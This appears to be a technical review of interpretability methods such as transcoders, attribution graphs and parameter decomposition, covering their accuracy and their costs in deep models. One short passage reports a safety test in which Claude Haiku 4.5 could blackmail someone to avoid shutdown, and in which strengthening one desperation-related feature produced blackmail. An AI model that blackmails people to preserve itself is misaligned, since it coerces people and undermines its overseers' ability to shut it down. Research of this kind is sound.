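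A chain is more likely to survive if either of two features can serve as each link. If the dictionary captures each feature with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a 20-link chain of this kind survives about 95% of the time. But reconstruction errors tend to be concentrated in the same texts, so on unusual prompts many links may be missing at once.

The second error makes unimportant features look important. Total influence uses the absolute values of edges, so paths that cancel count as if they added. Suppose feature A activates both P and Q with strength 1. P then raises the output by 1, and Q lowers it by 1. Ablating A changes nothing, because the two effects cancel. But the rescaled edges from P and Q to the output are both 0.5, so A's influence is

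$$1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5 = 1,$$

the highest possible value. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. That wouldn't help here, since P's rescaled edge would become 1 and A's influence would stay the same.

This overestimate can grow with depth, because longer chains allow more paths. If $N$ paths have equal strength $s$ and random signs, their sum is typically about $s\sqrt{N}$, while the sum of their absolute values is $sN$. With 10,000 paths, the second sum is about 100 times as large as the first. Signs in a trained model aren't random, but cancellation is probably common, since neighbouring layers in many models partly undo each other's changes.

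### When different features become active

An attribution graph also assumes that the same features stay active after a change. Li (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, using pairs of TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers, mostly in the six-layer Pythia-70M. Suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and three features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an ablation lowers the second score by 0.2, the third feature takes the second's place. The graph predicts only that the second feature's strength falls from 3.0 to 2.8, but it actually falls to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9.

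In the main pair of SAEs, ablating one feature changed the next layer's set of active features 84% of the time. The graph's predictions had a median relative error of 0.739, compared with 1 for predicting no change. Adding the predicted change to every feature's score and then selecting the top features again reduced the error to 0.121. For a pair of SAEs that keep every positive score, so that feature strengths never jump, the error was 0.075 without this step.

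Chains were much less accurate. When Li predicted the features in the middle layer, converted them back to activations and continued to the third layer, the error was 0.884, or 0.999 with the selection step. A single derivative through both layers, without converting to features in between, had an error of 0.053. The conversion loses any change in the part of the activations that the middle SAE fails to reconstruct. When one feature replaces another among the top few, the SAE's reconstruction changes abruptly even though the residual stream has barely changed, so the unreconstructed part changes by nearly the same amount in the opposite direction.

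For the same reason, predicting the features more accurately can make the predicted output worse. On subject–verb agreement, Li inserted the predicted features into the model while keeping the old unreconstructed part. The average error in the logit gap was 0.285 with the selection step, 0.146 without it, and 0.237 for a prediction of no change.

### Anthropic's perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues tested their CLT graphs by ablating every feature on 20 prompts. A feature's total influence best predicted how much ablating it changed the output, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its strength.

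*reward-lens* (2026) also suggests that direct contributions are a poor guide to causal effects. It examined two 32-layer models that score other models' answers, and compared each component's direct contribution to the score with the effect of patching that component. The rank correlations ranged from slightly positive to about −0.28. Late MLPs made the largest direct contributions, but patching early components had the largest effects.

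Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with how much the second feature's strength changed when they ablated the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, and few pairs had high influence but no measured effect. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features affect each other. But a rank correlation doesn't test whether predicted effects have the right size, and the comparison used absolute values, so it couldn't detect wrong signs. The ablations also covered only the feature's own layer and the next two.

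The strictest test made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared how their activations shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the predicted shift is $r$ times as long as the true one and their cosine is $c$, the normalised error is

$$r^2 - 2rc + 1.$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $r = 1$ this is exactly 0.4, so after one layer the replacement model's shift is about the right size but points partly in the wrong direction.

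The disagreement compounded over later layers. The predicted direction of the shift gradually became less accurate, but the predicted size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. A predicted shift three times too long would have an error of 5.2 even if the cosine were still 0.8. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation is responsible. When a change lengthens the residual stream, normalisation scales it down more in the original model but not in the replacement model.

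PLTs had similar cosines. Their normalised error was lower than the CLTs' one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries it grew slightly faster after several layers. This may be because CLT features can act across many layers in one step. The CLTs' advantage is small, and they do not solve the problem of predicting effects far downstream.

The interventions in the paper's case studies mostly worked as expected, but they were less demanding tests. Researchers usually changed a whole group of features, checked only whether other groups became stronger or weaker, and chose the layer range that gave the largest effect.

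### Steering a feature that writes to many layers

Researchers steer with an ordinary SAE feature by adding or subtracting its decoder vector at one layer. A CLT feature has decoder vectors for multiple layers, and subtracting all of them as the model runs can count the feature's effect twice.

Suppose a "Copenhagen" feature in layer 1 predicts that the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 will each write 1 unit of "Copenhagen", but layer 3 writes its unit only because layer 2 did. Subtracting 1 at layer 2 then also stops layer 3 from writing its unit. If the researcher subtracts another 1 at layer 3, the total becomes −1 instead of 0.

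*Constrained patching* avoids this by calculating the altered MLP outputs in advance. It takes the outputs from the unaltered run, subtracts the feature's contribution at each layer in a chosen range, and holds the outputs at these values. In the example, layers 2 and 3 both write 0, and the total is 0. After the last layer of the range, the model's MLPs run normally.

The method can't show how the MLPs inside the range would have responded to the change. If the range covers layers 1 to 5 and the change weakens a feature in layer 3, the MLP outputs in layers 4 and 5 stay fixed. Where the range ends therefore affects the result. In the invented acronym that ends in "DAG", the "Analytics" features work mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond. A range that includes those later layers blocks most of the effect the experiment is supposed to measure.

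Many direct edges are also almost certain to pass the test. With attention patterns frozen, subtracting a feature's decoder vectors lowers the input to the next feature by an amount determined by the same weights as the edge. If a graph contains the chain A to B to C, the experiment therefore provides little new evidence about A's effect on B. It provides more by showing whether C and the output then change as predicted. Even these changes can mislead if the CLT has skipped a step and lets A write C's result directly, because removing A's vectors then removes that result even if B plays no part.

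The experiments freeze attention patterns, as the graphs do, so they miss any effect a change has on those patterns. They also often need exaggerated changes. When suppressing features, Ameisen and colleagues usually set them to the negative of their original strength instead of zero, and they had to multiply one feature's strength by −5 before the output visibly changed.

*Iterative patching* recalculates the CLT features in each layer of the range after the change, so it includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks. But the CLT computes these effects, so they are weaker evidence about the original model. Repeatedly converting activations to features and back also lets errors accumulate.

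### Predicting which features will steer

Features with nearly identical descriptions can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that respond to the word "green" and promote green-related words. Both were active when a Claude model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

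The two features differed in their connections, with the first feeding features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the second mostly feeding features for colour codes. As these connections suggested, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to a question about green's colour code from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

To check whether this generalises, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different information about them. Anthropic weighted the connections by coactivation to reduce interference. The score is

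$$\frac{\text{rank of the correct feature} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1},$$

so 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream features helped more than promoted tokens did, but the predictions were still poor. In a group of five, a score of 0.381 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.5, compared with 3 for guessing. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the result as preliminary.

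The same approach helped in a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections suggesting that it was involved in acting on desperation rather than discussing it. That feature was also the only one of them that made the model blackmail someone when strengthened.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) similarly found that the inputs that activate a feature are poor predictors of its effect on the output. Strongly amplifying a feature that responds to "primary" made a model repeat "school", apparently continuing the phrase. Features worked better for steering if amplifying them once, on a neutral prompt, made their associated words likely. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) found that simple statistics of a feature can predict the side effects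 of steering with it, but the statistics that work vary with the model and the dictionary.

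## What it costs to cover a hundred layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs many more parameters in deep models because each feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later one. In Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, a feature in the first layer would need 126 decoder vectors. The deepest model with a published CLT appears to have 36 layers.

### Counting the parameters

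Features in the first of $L$ layers write to $L$ layers, those in the second to $L-1$, and so on. The number of decoder matrices is therefore

$$L + (L-1) + \cdots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2},$$

which is 8,001 for 126 layers. Suppose each layer has 100,000 features and the residual stream has 16,384 dimensions, as in Llama 3.1 405B. Each matrix then has 1.64 billion entries, so the decoders hold about 13 trillion parameters. The encoders need only one matrix per layer, or about 0.2 trillion parameters in total.

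Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) have one encoder and one decoder per layer. With the same number of features, they have 0.41 trillion parameters, about as many as the model itself. If the features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) write only to their own layer and the next four, it has $5 \times 126 - 10 = 620$ decoder matrices. Subtracting 10 accounts for the last four layers, which have fewer than four layers after them.

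Training compute can be estimated from these counts. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a standard rule of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, plus the compute for running the language model. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. For the 9B model, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimated 3,844 hours. Both estimates assume that the GPU runs at half its maximum speed, and the six-operation rule reproduces them to within about 6%. Under that rule, the second estimate is about 18 times the first because the larger CLT has six times as many parameters and is trained on three times as many tokens.

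Applied to the 126-layer example, with 3 billion tokens, the rule gives these figures:

| Design | Decoder matrices | Parameters, including encoders | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLTs | 126 | 0.41 trillion | 4,100 |
| CLT with a five-layer window | 620 | 1.2 trillion | 12,000 |
| Full CLT | 8,001 | 13.3 trillion | 133,000 |

Running the language model to collect its activations would add about 1,350 hours in each case.

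Memory is probably a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. The full CLT's parameters take up 27 terabytes at 16 bits each. Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores two more numbers per parameter, which add 107 terabytes at 32 bits each. Just holding all this would take nearly 1,700 H100s, and that many could do the arithmetic in about three days.

These figures depend heavily on the stream width and the number of features per layer. Kimi K3, with 93 layers and a narrower stream of 7,168 dimensions, would need about 3.1 trillion decoder parameters at 100,000 features per layer. But that feature count is modest. The largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer model had almost 600,000 features per layer, and using that many would bring the 126-layer CLT to nearly 80 trillion parameters.

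Training also requires storing activations from every layer. According to the joint report on circuit tracing by Lindsey and colleagues, 1 billion tokens' worth of activations from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model takes up over 130 terabytes. The same number of tokens would take up about 8,000 terabytes for the 126-layer example. A CLT needs the data from every layer at once, whereas researchers can train PLTs on the same data a few layers at a time.

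### What each saving leaves untouched

Only a few features are active on any token, so most of the decoder's multiplications are by zero. *Sparse kernels* are GPU routines that skip these by fetching only the decoder vectors of active features. McDougall and colleagues used them to make the training compute for Gemma Scope 2 grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. But all the decoder vectors still have to be in memory, and the encoder still has to evaluate every feature to find the active ones.

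Sparse kernels are also slower than ordinary multiplication when many features are active. In tests of CLT-Forge by Draye and colleagues, the break-even point was about 20 active features when the dictionary was 8 times as wide as the stream, and about 100 when it was 32 times as wide. The software therefore starts training with ordinary multiplication and switches to sparse kernels once few enough features are active.

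*Sharding* splits the parameters over many GPUs. This reduces the memory each GPU needs but not the total, and the GPUs have to exchange data. Anthropic gave each GPU a share of the features, so every GPU computed a partial prediction for every layer, and the GPUs added these up over the network. Ameisen and colleagues calculate that, with this set-up, a CLT needs as much arithmetic per GPU as PLTs do but $L$ times as much network bandwidth.

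They also proposed a different split, which Zhuo and colleagues used for their CLT on Qwen3-8B. Each GPU predicts a few dimensions of every MLP output from all the active features, so the GPUs need to exchange only the active features. On 128 GPUs, this split made a training step 1.9 times as fast, and adding sparse kernels raised the speedup to 2.9 times. Only 360 of the CLT's 1.2 million features are active on each token, so the decoder's arithmetic shrank by far more than that. The encoder's computation and the slow fetching of scattered vectors probably explain much of the difference.

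*Quantization* stores each number with fewer bits. Lindsey and colleagues found that 16-bit parameters work well. Draye and colleagues stored activations with 8 bits and compressed them further, which cut the data for a 300-million-token run from about 20 terabytes to 4. However, the 8-bit version had a reconstruction error of 12.5%, which could matter for a CLT whose own error is of similar size. Going from 32 bits to 8 also makes the decoders only four times smaller, and doubling the number of layers cancels that saving.

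Another way to save storage is to compute activations during training and keep only a small buffer of them, but this limits how thoroughly researchers can shuffle the tokens. Ameisen and colleagues got significantly worse results without shuffling, while Lindsey and colleagues found little effect on the final CLT.

### Sharing decoders between features

The savings above keep every decoder vector. Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing most of them by giving each feature a single vector and learning one linear map for each pair of layers, shared by all features:

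$$D_{k\to\ell} = M_{k\to\ell}\,D_k.$$

In the 126-layer example, the features' own vectors take 0.2 trillion parameters, and the 7,875 maps take another 2.1 trillion. Restricting each map to rank 512, which means passing the vector through a bottleneck of 512 numbers, reduces their total to 0.13 trillion parameters. The decoders then have about 0.34 trillion parameters instead of 13 trillion.

This works only to the extent that features change direction together. The linear maps for mathematical concepts suggest that much of the drift is shared, but a feature that rotates differently from the others would be reconstructed badly. The maps also act on sums of decoder vectors, in which most entries are nonzero, so sparse kernels can't skip any of the maps' arithmetic. The encoders and the activation data still need the same resources.

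Related designs have had mixed results. Lindsey and colleagues tested an *incremental CLT* on GPT-2, in which features that start at different layers share the decoder vectors for each target layer. It did about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters and, with a skip connection, about as well as an ordinary CLT of that size. A version in which each feature uses the same decoder vector at every layer, apart from learned scaling and offsets, did no better. Demou and colleagues' factorised crosscoders also share weights between features but are hardly smaller than standard ones.

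A limited window is simpler and reduces the number of decoder matrices in the example from 8,001 to 620. Features can still skip layers within the window, but a feature that persists through all 126 layers would need about 25 copies instead of one, so some of the long chains that CLTs are meant to remove would return. In tests with crosscoders, Anthropic also found no low-compute compromise.

### Costs in practice

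Draye and colleagues trained a CLT for the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B on 300 million tokens. The CLT had 65,536 features per layer and about 20 billion parameters in total. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU hours, whereas the rule that matches Anthropic's estimates gives only about 20. Training can therefore take several times as much GPU time as estimated, at least with academic software.

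With JumpReLU, researchers can't set the number of active features directly, so they often need more than one training run to reach the number they want. Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 active features and got 452. By the end of training, 41% of that CLT's features were dead, and dead features take up as much memory as useful ones. When they fixed the number of active features in advance, 3% were dead.

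McDougall and colleagues shortened crosscoder training by starting from trained single-layer models, which are easier to train in parallel. They went through the layers in order and left out features that closely matched one already chosen from an earlier layer. The crosscoder's decoder vectors stayed fairly close to their starting values during training, so the single-layer features were good approximations. The finished crosscoder is still as large as one trained from scratch.

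Better accuracy also requires many more features. Zhuo and colleagues found that the unexplained variance falls in proportion to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of features per layer. Doubling the features removes only about 11% of it. If the trend continued, halving it would take about 76 times as many features. Their CLT already has about 94 billion parameters for a model with 8 billion, and they say that the growth of the decoder kept them from training a larger one.

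### The deepest models covered so far

The table lists the deepest models for which public dictionaries seem to exist as of late 2026, along with some smaller ones.

| Model | Layers | Published dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | CLT |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | CLT |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | CLT |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | CLT |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | CLT, 32,768 features per layer |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | PLTs, 163,840 features per layer |
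| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | PLTs, up to about 262,000 features per layer |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 | SAEs, 40,960 features per layer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | SAE at layer 50 |

Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced the release of the CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and the one for Qwen3 1.7B comes from bluelightai's *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders*. Anthropic also trained CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku but has not disclosed how many layers that model has.

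For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind released SAEs and PLTs for every layer of all five Gemma 3 sizes, but CLTs only for the 270M and 1B models. The largest PLTs for the 27B model have about 175 billion parameters in total, while a CLT with the same features would have about 2.8 trillion.

The collection has crosscoders that cover four layers for all five model sizes. In the 27B model, these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. A crosscoder on these layers can show that a feature changed direction between layers 16 and 31, but not which layers in between changed it.

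The Qwen3 PLTs made circuit tracing possible in models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes its work with them as the largest feature circuit study on open models so far. The study also tested the behaviour of Qwen3 32B but could not trace its circuits, because the collection has no transcoders for that model.

For deeper models, the published dictionaries describe activations but don't replace any MLPs. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers, but its SAEs were trained only on text about coding. For Llama 3.3 70B, Neuronpedia hosts a single SAE, which can't show how one layer's features produce the next layer's.

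Smaller groups reach these limits much earlier. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) at first covered only six of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B because of memory constraints. It later trained PLTs for all 32, but with just 4,096 features each, the same as the number of dimensions in the residual stream. *Chessformer* (2026) trained a CLT on only two layers of a chess model, partly to save compute. By contrast, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used 32 H200 GPUs to train PLTs for Llama 3.1 8B.

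### Whether a CLT is worth the extra parameters

Ameisen and colleagues argue that reaching a given level of understanding takes no more compute with CLTs than with PLTs, and probably less. In their tests, CLTs needed few enough features to make up for the extra compute each one takes, even without sparse kernels. Training also happens only once, so its compute is spread over all the graphs researchers later make.

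The only model of known depth behind this argument has 18 layers, 17 of them with MLPs. Greater depth makes the comparison harder for CLTs. A PLT feature has two vectors, one to read and one to write. A CLT feature has one to read and an average of $(L+1)/2$ to write, so it has

$$\frac{1 + (L+1)/2}{2} = \frac{L+3}{4}$$

times as many parameters. With 17 MLPs the ratio is 5, and with 126 it is about 32. To break even on parameters, a CLT feature would have to replace an average of 5 PLT features in the first case and 32 in the second. Some features persist that long, but a feature that matters at only one layer saves nothing. With a five-layer window the ratio is at most 3. Sparse kernels would make the comparison of compute more favourable to CLTs, but not the comparison of memory.

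Using the model's own neurons takes far fewer resources. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear map to correct the output. The resulting replacement models matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. The linear maps for the 126-layer example would need about 34 billion parameters.

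Transcoders also partly duplicate these neurons. In the late layers of Gemma 3 1B, 58% of feature activations came from features that closely match a single neuron, and in the 27B model the share was 83%. But many specific concepts have no matching neuron. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Each neuron also belongs to a single layer, so a graph built from neurons would keep the long chains that a CLT merges.

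## Decomposing attention and weights as well as MLPs

Transcoders replace only a model's MLPs, even when every layer has one, and attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns can't explain why the model attended to a particular token. Some researchers now describe attention with sparse features too. Others decompose the model's weights, which lets them treat attention and MLPs in the same way.

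### What frozen attention leaves out

Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally, and a later sentence breaks off after "Aunt". An induction head lets the model continue with "Sally". Anthropic's researchers made an attribution graph for such a text in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found edges from features for the word "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not why the model chose it over the other earlier words. The head picks out "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it, and it makes that match while computing its attention pattern, which the graph takes as given.

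The graph omits more when the model must compute something to determine where to attend. In another test, Haiku had to say whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. It answered B, and the graph traced this to the token "B" and to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers later found three features active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions confirmed that these features mattered for the answer. They suspect that attention heads use such features to find the correct option and copy its letter. If so, the model first identifies the year, then marks option B as correct, then copies the letter, and the graph contains only the last of these steps.

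### Explaining where a head looks

For every pair of tokens, an attention head computes a score, and a function called the *softmax* turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at the token that is looking (the *query* side) and $x_j$ the stream at the token it may look at (the *key* side), the score is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j,$$

leaving out a constant factor and the effect of the tokens' positions. Now suppose a dictionary rewrites both vectors as sums of features, with strengths $a_f$ and $b_g$ and directions $d_f$ and $d_g$. The score then splits into one term for each pair of features:

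$$s_{ij} = \sum_f \sum_g a_f\, b_g\; d_f^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_g + \text{terms that contain errors}.$$

In the example, the largest term might pair the query-side feature "this word is Aunt" with the key-side feature "the previous word was Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through such interactions and adds them to attribution graphs. A researcher can then trace backwards from both features of a pair.

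The number of feature pairs grows quickly. With 100 active features at each token, one head has 10,000 pairs for every two tokens, and all the heads of Llama 3.1 70B together have 51 million. Several heads may also share one behaviour, so each head's pairs explain only part of it. Errors in the two tokens' vectors also compound. If features supply 80% of each vector's contribution to the score, pairs of features supply only about 64% of it.

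The attention a token gets depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. A token that scores 3 gets 95% of the attention if there is one other token and it scores 0, but only 51% if there are 19 others that score 0. A full explanation therefore has to cover why the other tokens scored lower.

Researchers can also look for the important subspaces directly, without listing pairs of features. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the joint space of queries and keys into a few low-dimensional, interpretable parts. An attention score is high when the query and key align within one of these parts. The team first studied the method in a simplified setting, then applied it to large language models.

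### Replacing every module of a chess network

A *low-rank sparse attention* module, or Lorsa, does for an attention layer what a transcoder does for an MLP. It replaces the layer's heads with thousands of tiny ones, only a few of which are active at each token. A tiny head computes attention weights in the usual way, but it moves just one number from each token and writes along one direction. If $A^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ at token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $w_h$ is the direction it reads, its strength is

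$$z^h_i = \sum_j A^h_{ij}\,(w_h \cdot x_j).$$

The terms of this sum show which tokens the head's strength came from. Each tiny head still has its own queries and keys, so explaining why it attended to a particular token takes another step.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, trained Lorsas and transcoders for all 15 layers of BT4, a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They believe they are the first to decompose both the attention and the MLPs of a whole transformer. The network's 64 tokens are the squares of the board. Each module has 16,384 features, with 30 active per square. Three chess players rated how consistently the features and the network's own neurons responded, from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and neurons 2.05.

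In every layer, the average reconstruction error was less than 0.3 times the length of the module's output, and the replacements explained more than 60% of the variance. The variance figure looks worse partly because it excludes whatever is the same in every output, which is easy to reconstruct. Lorsas did worst in the middle layers. These figures describe one module at a time, so they don't show how errors would build up if all 30 replacements ran together.

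To trace a move, Lin and colleagues subtracted a feature's vector from the residual stream of the original network and let the later layers run normally. They measured how the later features and the probabilities of the moves changed. Attention patterns could respond to the change, unlike in methods that freeze them. But the measured effect includes everything that passes through features in between, so a link between two features may be indirect.

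Their main example is a position in which White can checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. One feature in layer 0 marks squares that an enemy rook defends, and it is inactive on h7. When the researchers set its strength on h7 to match the neighbouring square, three features in layer 1 and one in layer 8 switched off, two in layer 13 became weaker, and the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. This is a plausible chain across most of the network, from whether a rook defends h7 to the choice of move.

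The researchers also traced the network's uncertainty about the move to White's pawn on g2. Removing the pawn doesn't affect the checkmate, but it raised the move's probability to 91.7%. Ablating a layer-0 feature that detects this pawn, with the board unchanged, raised it to 90.6%. The close match confirms what the feature represents. It is weaker evidence about the later steps, because ablating a pawn detector in the first layer is almost the same as removing the pawn.

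The checkmate works because a bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Lorsa features in layers 1, 7 and 8 carry this information from d3 to h7. Blocking all three from reading d3 lowered the move's probability only to 23.4%. Subtracting each feature's vector twice lowered it to 0.7%, and Lin and colleagues describe the result as cross-layer superposition. But subtracting a vector twice leaves its negative in the residual stream, which could cause errors in later layers even if they have other sources for the same information. Three layers that each move the same information also look more like redundant paths than parts of one feature.

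### Splitting weights into parts

Transcoders and Lorsas replace a model's modules with new ones that approximate their outputs, possibly through different steps. *Parameter decomposition* instead writes the model's own weights as a sum of parts. The first version, *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), made each part as large as the whole network, so 1,000 parts took 1,000 times the network's memory. It also required researchers to guess in advance how many parts an input would use.

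Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the parts much smaller. Their method, SPD, starts by splitting each weight matrix into *subcomponents*:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

A subcomponent reads the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, so the method can handle superposition.

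Next, a small trained network predicts how necessary each subcomponent is for the current input. This *causal importance*, $g_c$, runs from 0 to 1. The method then weakens the subcomponents by random amounts within the range that $g_c$ allows:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $g_c$ is 1, the subcomponent stays as it is. If $g_c$ is 0.2, its strength can be anything from 20% to 100%. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network so that the weakened model still gives the original output. Another loss term pushes every $g_c$ towards zero, so the method marks a subcomponent as necessary only if the output suffers without it.

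Because the amounts removed are random, the output has to stay about the same whichever combination of unnecessary subcomponents is removed. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone shifts the logit by 5, so both count as necessary.

The same rule makes it hard to split one mechanism into many narrow ones. Suppose a mechanism multiplies a number by 1, and a decomposition tries to use one copy of it for texts about dogs and another for texts about cats. The parts have to add up to the original weight, so a third part must multiply by −1. On a text about dogs, the first copy alone gives the right result. But the other two parts are supposedly unnecessary there, so either may be switched on. Adding the second copy doubles the result, and adding only the third part makes it zero.

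Lookup tables, which CLTs can use to skip steps, should fail for a similar reason. A table with one part for each training text would work if only the part for the current text were on, but not if some of the other parts were on too.

Redundant paths remain a problem. In an OR gate with A and B both active, the method can mark either one as necessary and the other as unnecessary, and the penalty favours marking only one. The result describes what is enough to produce the output but may leave out an active path.

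### Functions spread over two and three MLPs

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks in which several MLPs compute the same functions together. One network had 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLPs, and had learned to compute $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 inputs. It computed each function using several neurons spread across both MLPs.

SPD found one component per input for the matrices leading into the neurons, and each component used nearly the same neurons in both MLPs as the original function. The matrices leading out of the neurons formed a single large component across both layers, because the network needed all of them for every input. SPD gave the same result on a network with 102 inputs and 51 neurons in three MLPs, whereas APD had struggled with more than two layers.

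This is direct evidence that parameter decomposition can recover a function spread across layers. However, each subcomponent lies within a single matrix, and the researchers knew from the network's design which subcomponents belonged together. The results also varied with the random starting point, and in the two-layer network the subcomponents' contributions were slightly too large.

### From toy networks to a language model

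*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD) to decompose the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the deepest network in the study. Removing supposedly unnecessary subcomponents at random rarely finds the combination whose removal does the most damage, so VPD also searches for such combinations and trains against them. A second change penalises subcomponents that are necessary on many inputs, which discourages one subcomponent from performing two unrelated functions.

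Of the 38,912 subcomponents available to VPD, about 10,000 were used, with an average of 205 needed per token. To judge the decomposition's quality, the researchers compared the decomposed model with earlier stages of the original model's training. With all subcomponents switched on, it predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. The matching point fell to 27% when subcomponents were randomly removed, and to about 12% when only the necessary ones were kept.

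The decomposition still fails under some combinations of removals. The divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination and 25 after 160 steps, which means that removing certain subcomponents that the decomposition treats as unnecessary destroys the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough, but they don't think perfect robustness is desirable, since a long enough search can exploit tiny interference from parts that normally play almost no role.

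### VPD compared with transcoders

The same study trained PLTs and CLTs on the four-layer model and replaced all four MLPs at once. With their usual training, both increased the prediction loss more than VPD did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting parts. But VPD had an advantage because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's output.

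The researchers therefore also trained transcoders on the final output, in two ways. In one, each transcoder received the altered residual stream, which included the errors of earlier transcoders, and in the other it received the original model's stream. The table shows how much the prediction loss rose in each test.

| Method | Tested with earlier errors | Tested with original inputs |
|---|---|---|
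| PLTs trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| PLTs trained with original inputs | 2.9 to 3.5 | 0.18 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

CLTs behaved like PLTs. The best transcoders matched or beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for and failed under the others. This confirms the earlier worry that transcoders trained together learn to correct one another's errors instead of imitating their own MLPs. Training each PLT alone gave steadier results. A single PLT raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 and all four together by 0.56 to 0.99, so errors accumulated even over four layers.

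VPD also used about the same number of subcomponents, 6,500 to 7,000 in these runs, when the researchers made eight times as many available. PLTs and CLTs used more features whenever more were available. But VPD's results depended more on the random seed. The most similar pairs of read or write vectors from two runs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for ordinary PLTs and 0.61 for CLTs.

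VPD was also trained on 26 times as much data as the transcoders. Its 400,000 steps covered about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the language model itself was trained on. The network that predicts causal importance takes the inputs to all 24 matrices at once, a total of 27,648 numbers per token. For a model with the same proportions but 126 layers and a 16,384-dimensional residual stream, it would take about 18.6 million numbers per token. This part of the method would have to change before anyone could apply it to such a model.

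### Components that span heads

In a transformer, one large matrix produces the queries for all heads in a layer, and another produces the keys. A subcomponent of either matrix can therefore act in several heads at once, and most of those in the language model did. Multiplying out the query and key sums gives the same kind of pairs as query-key attribution, but between parts of the weights instead of features. The second layer used only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs, few enough to inspect individually.

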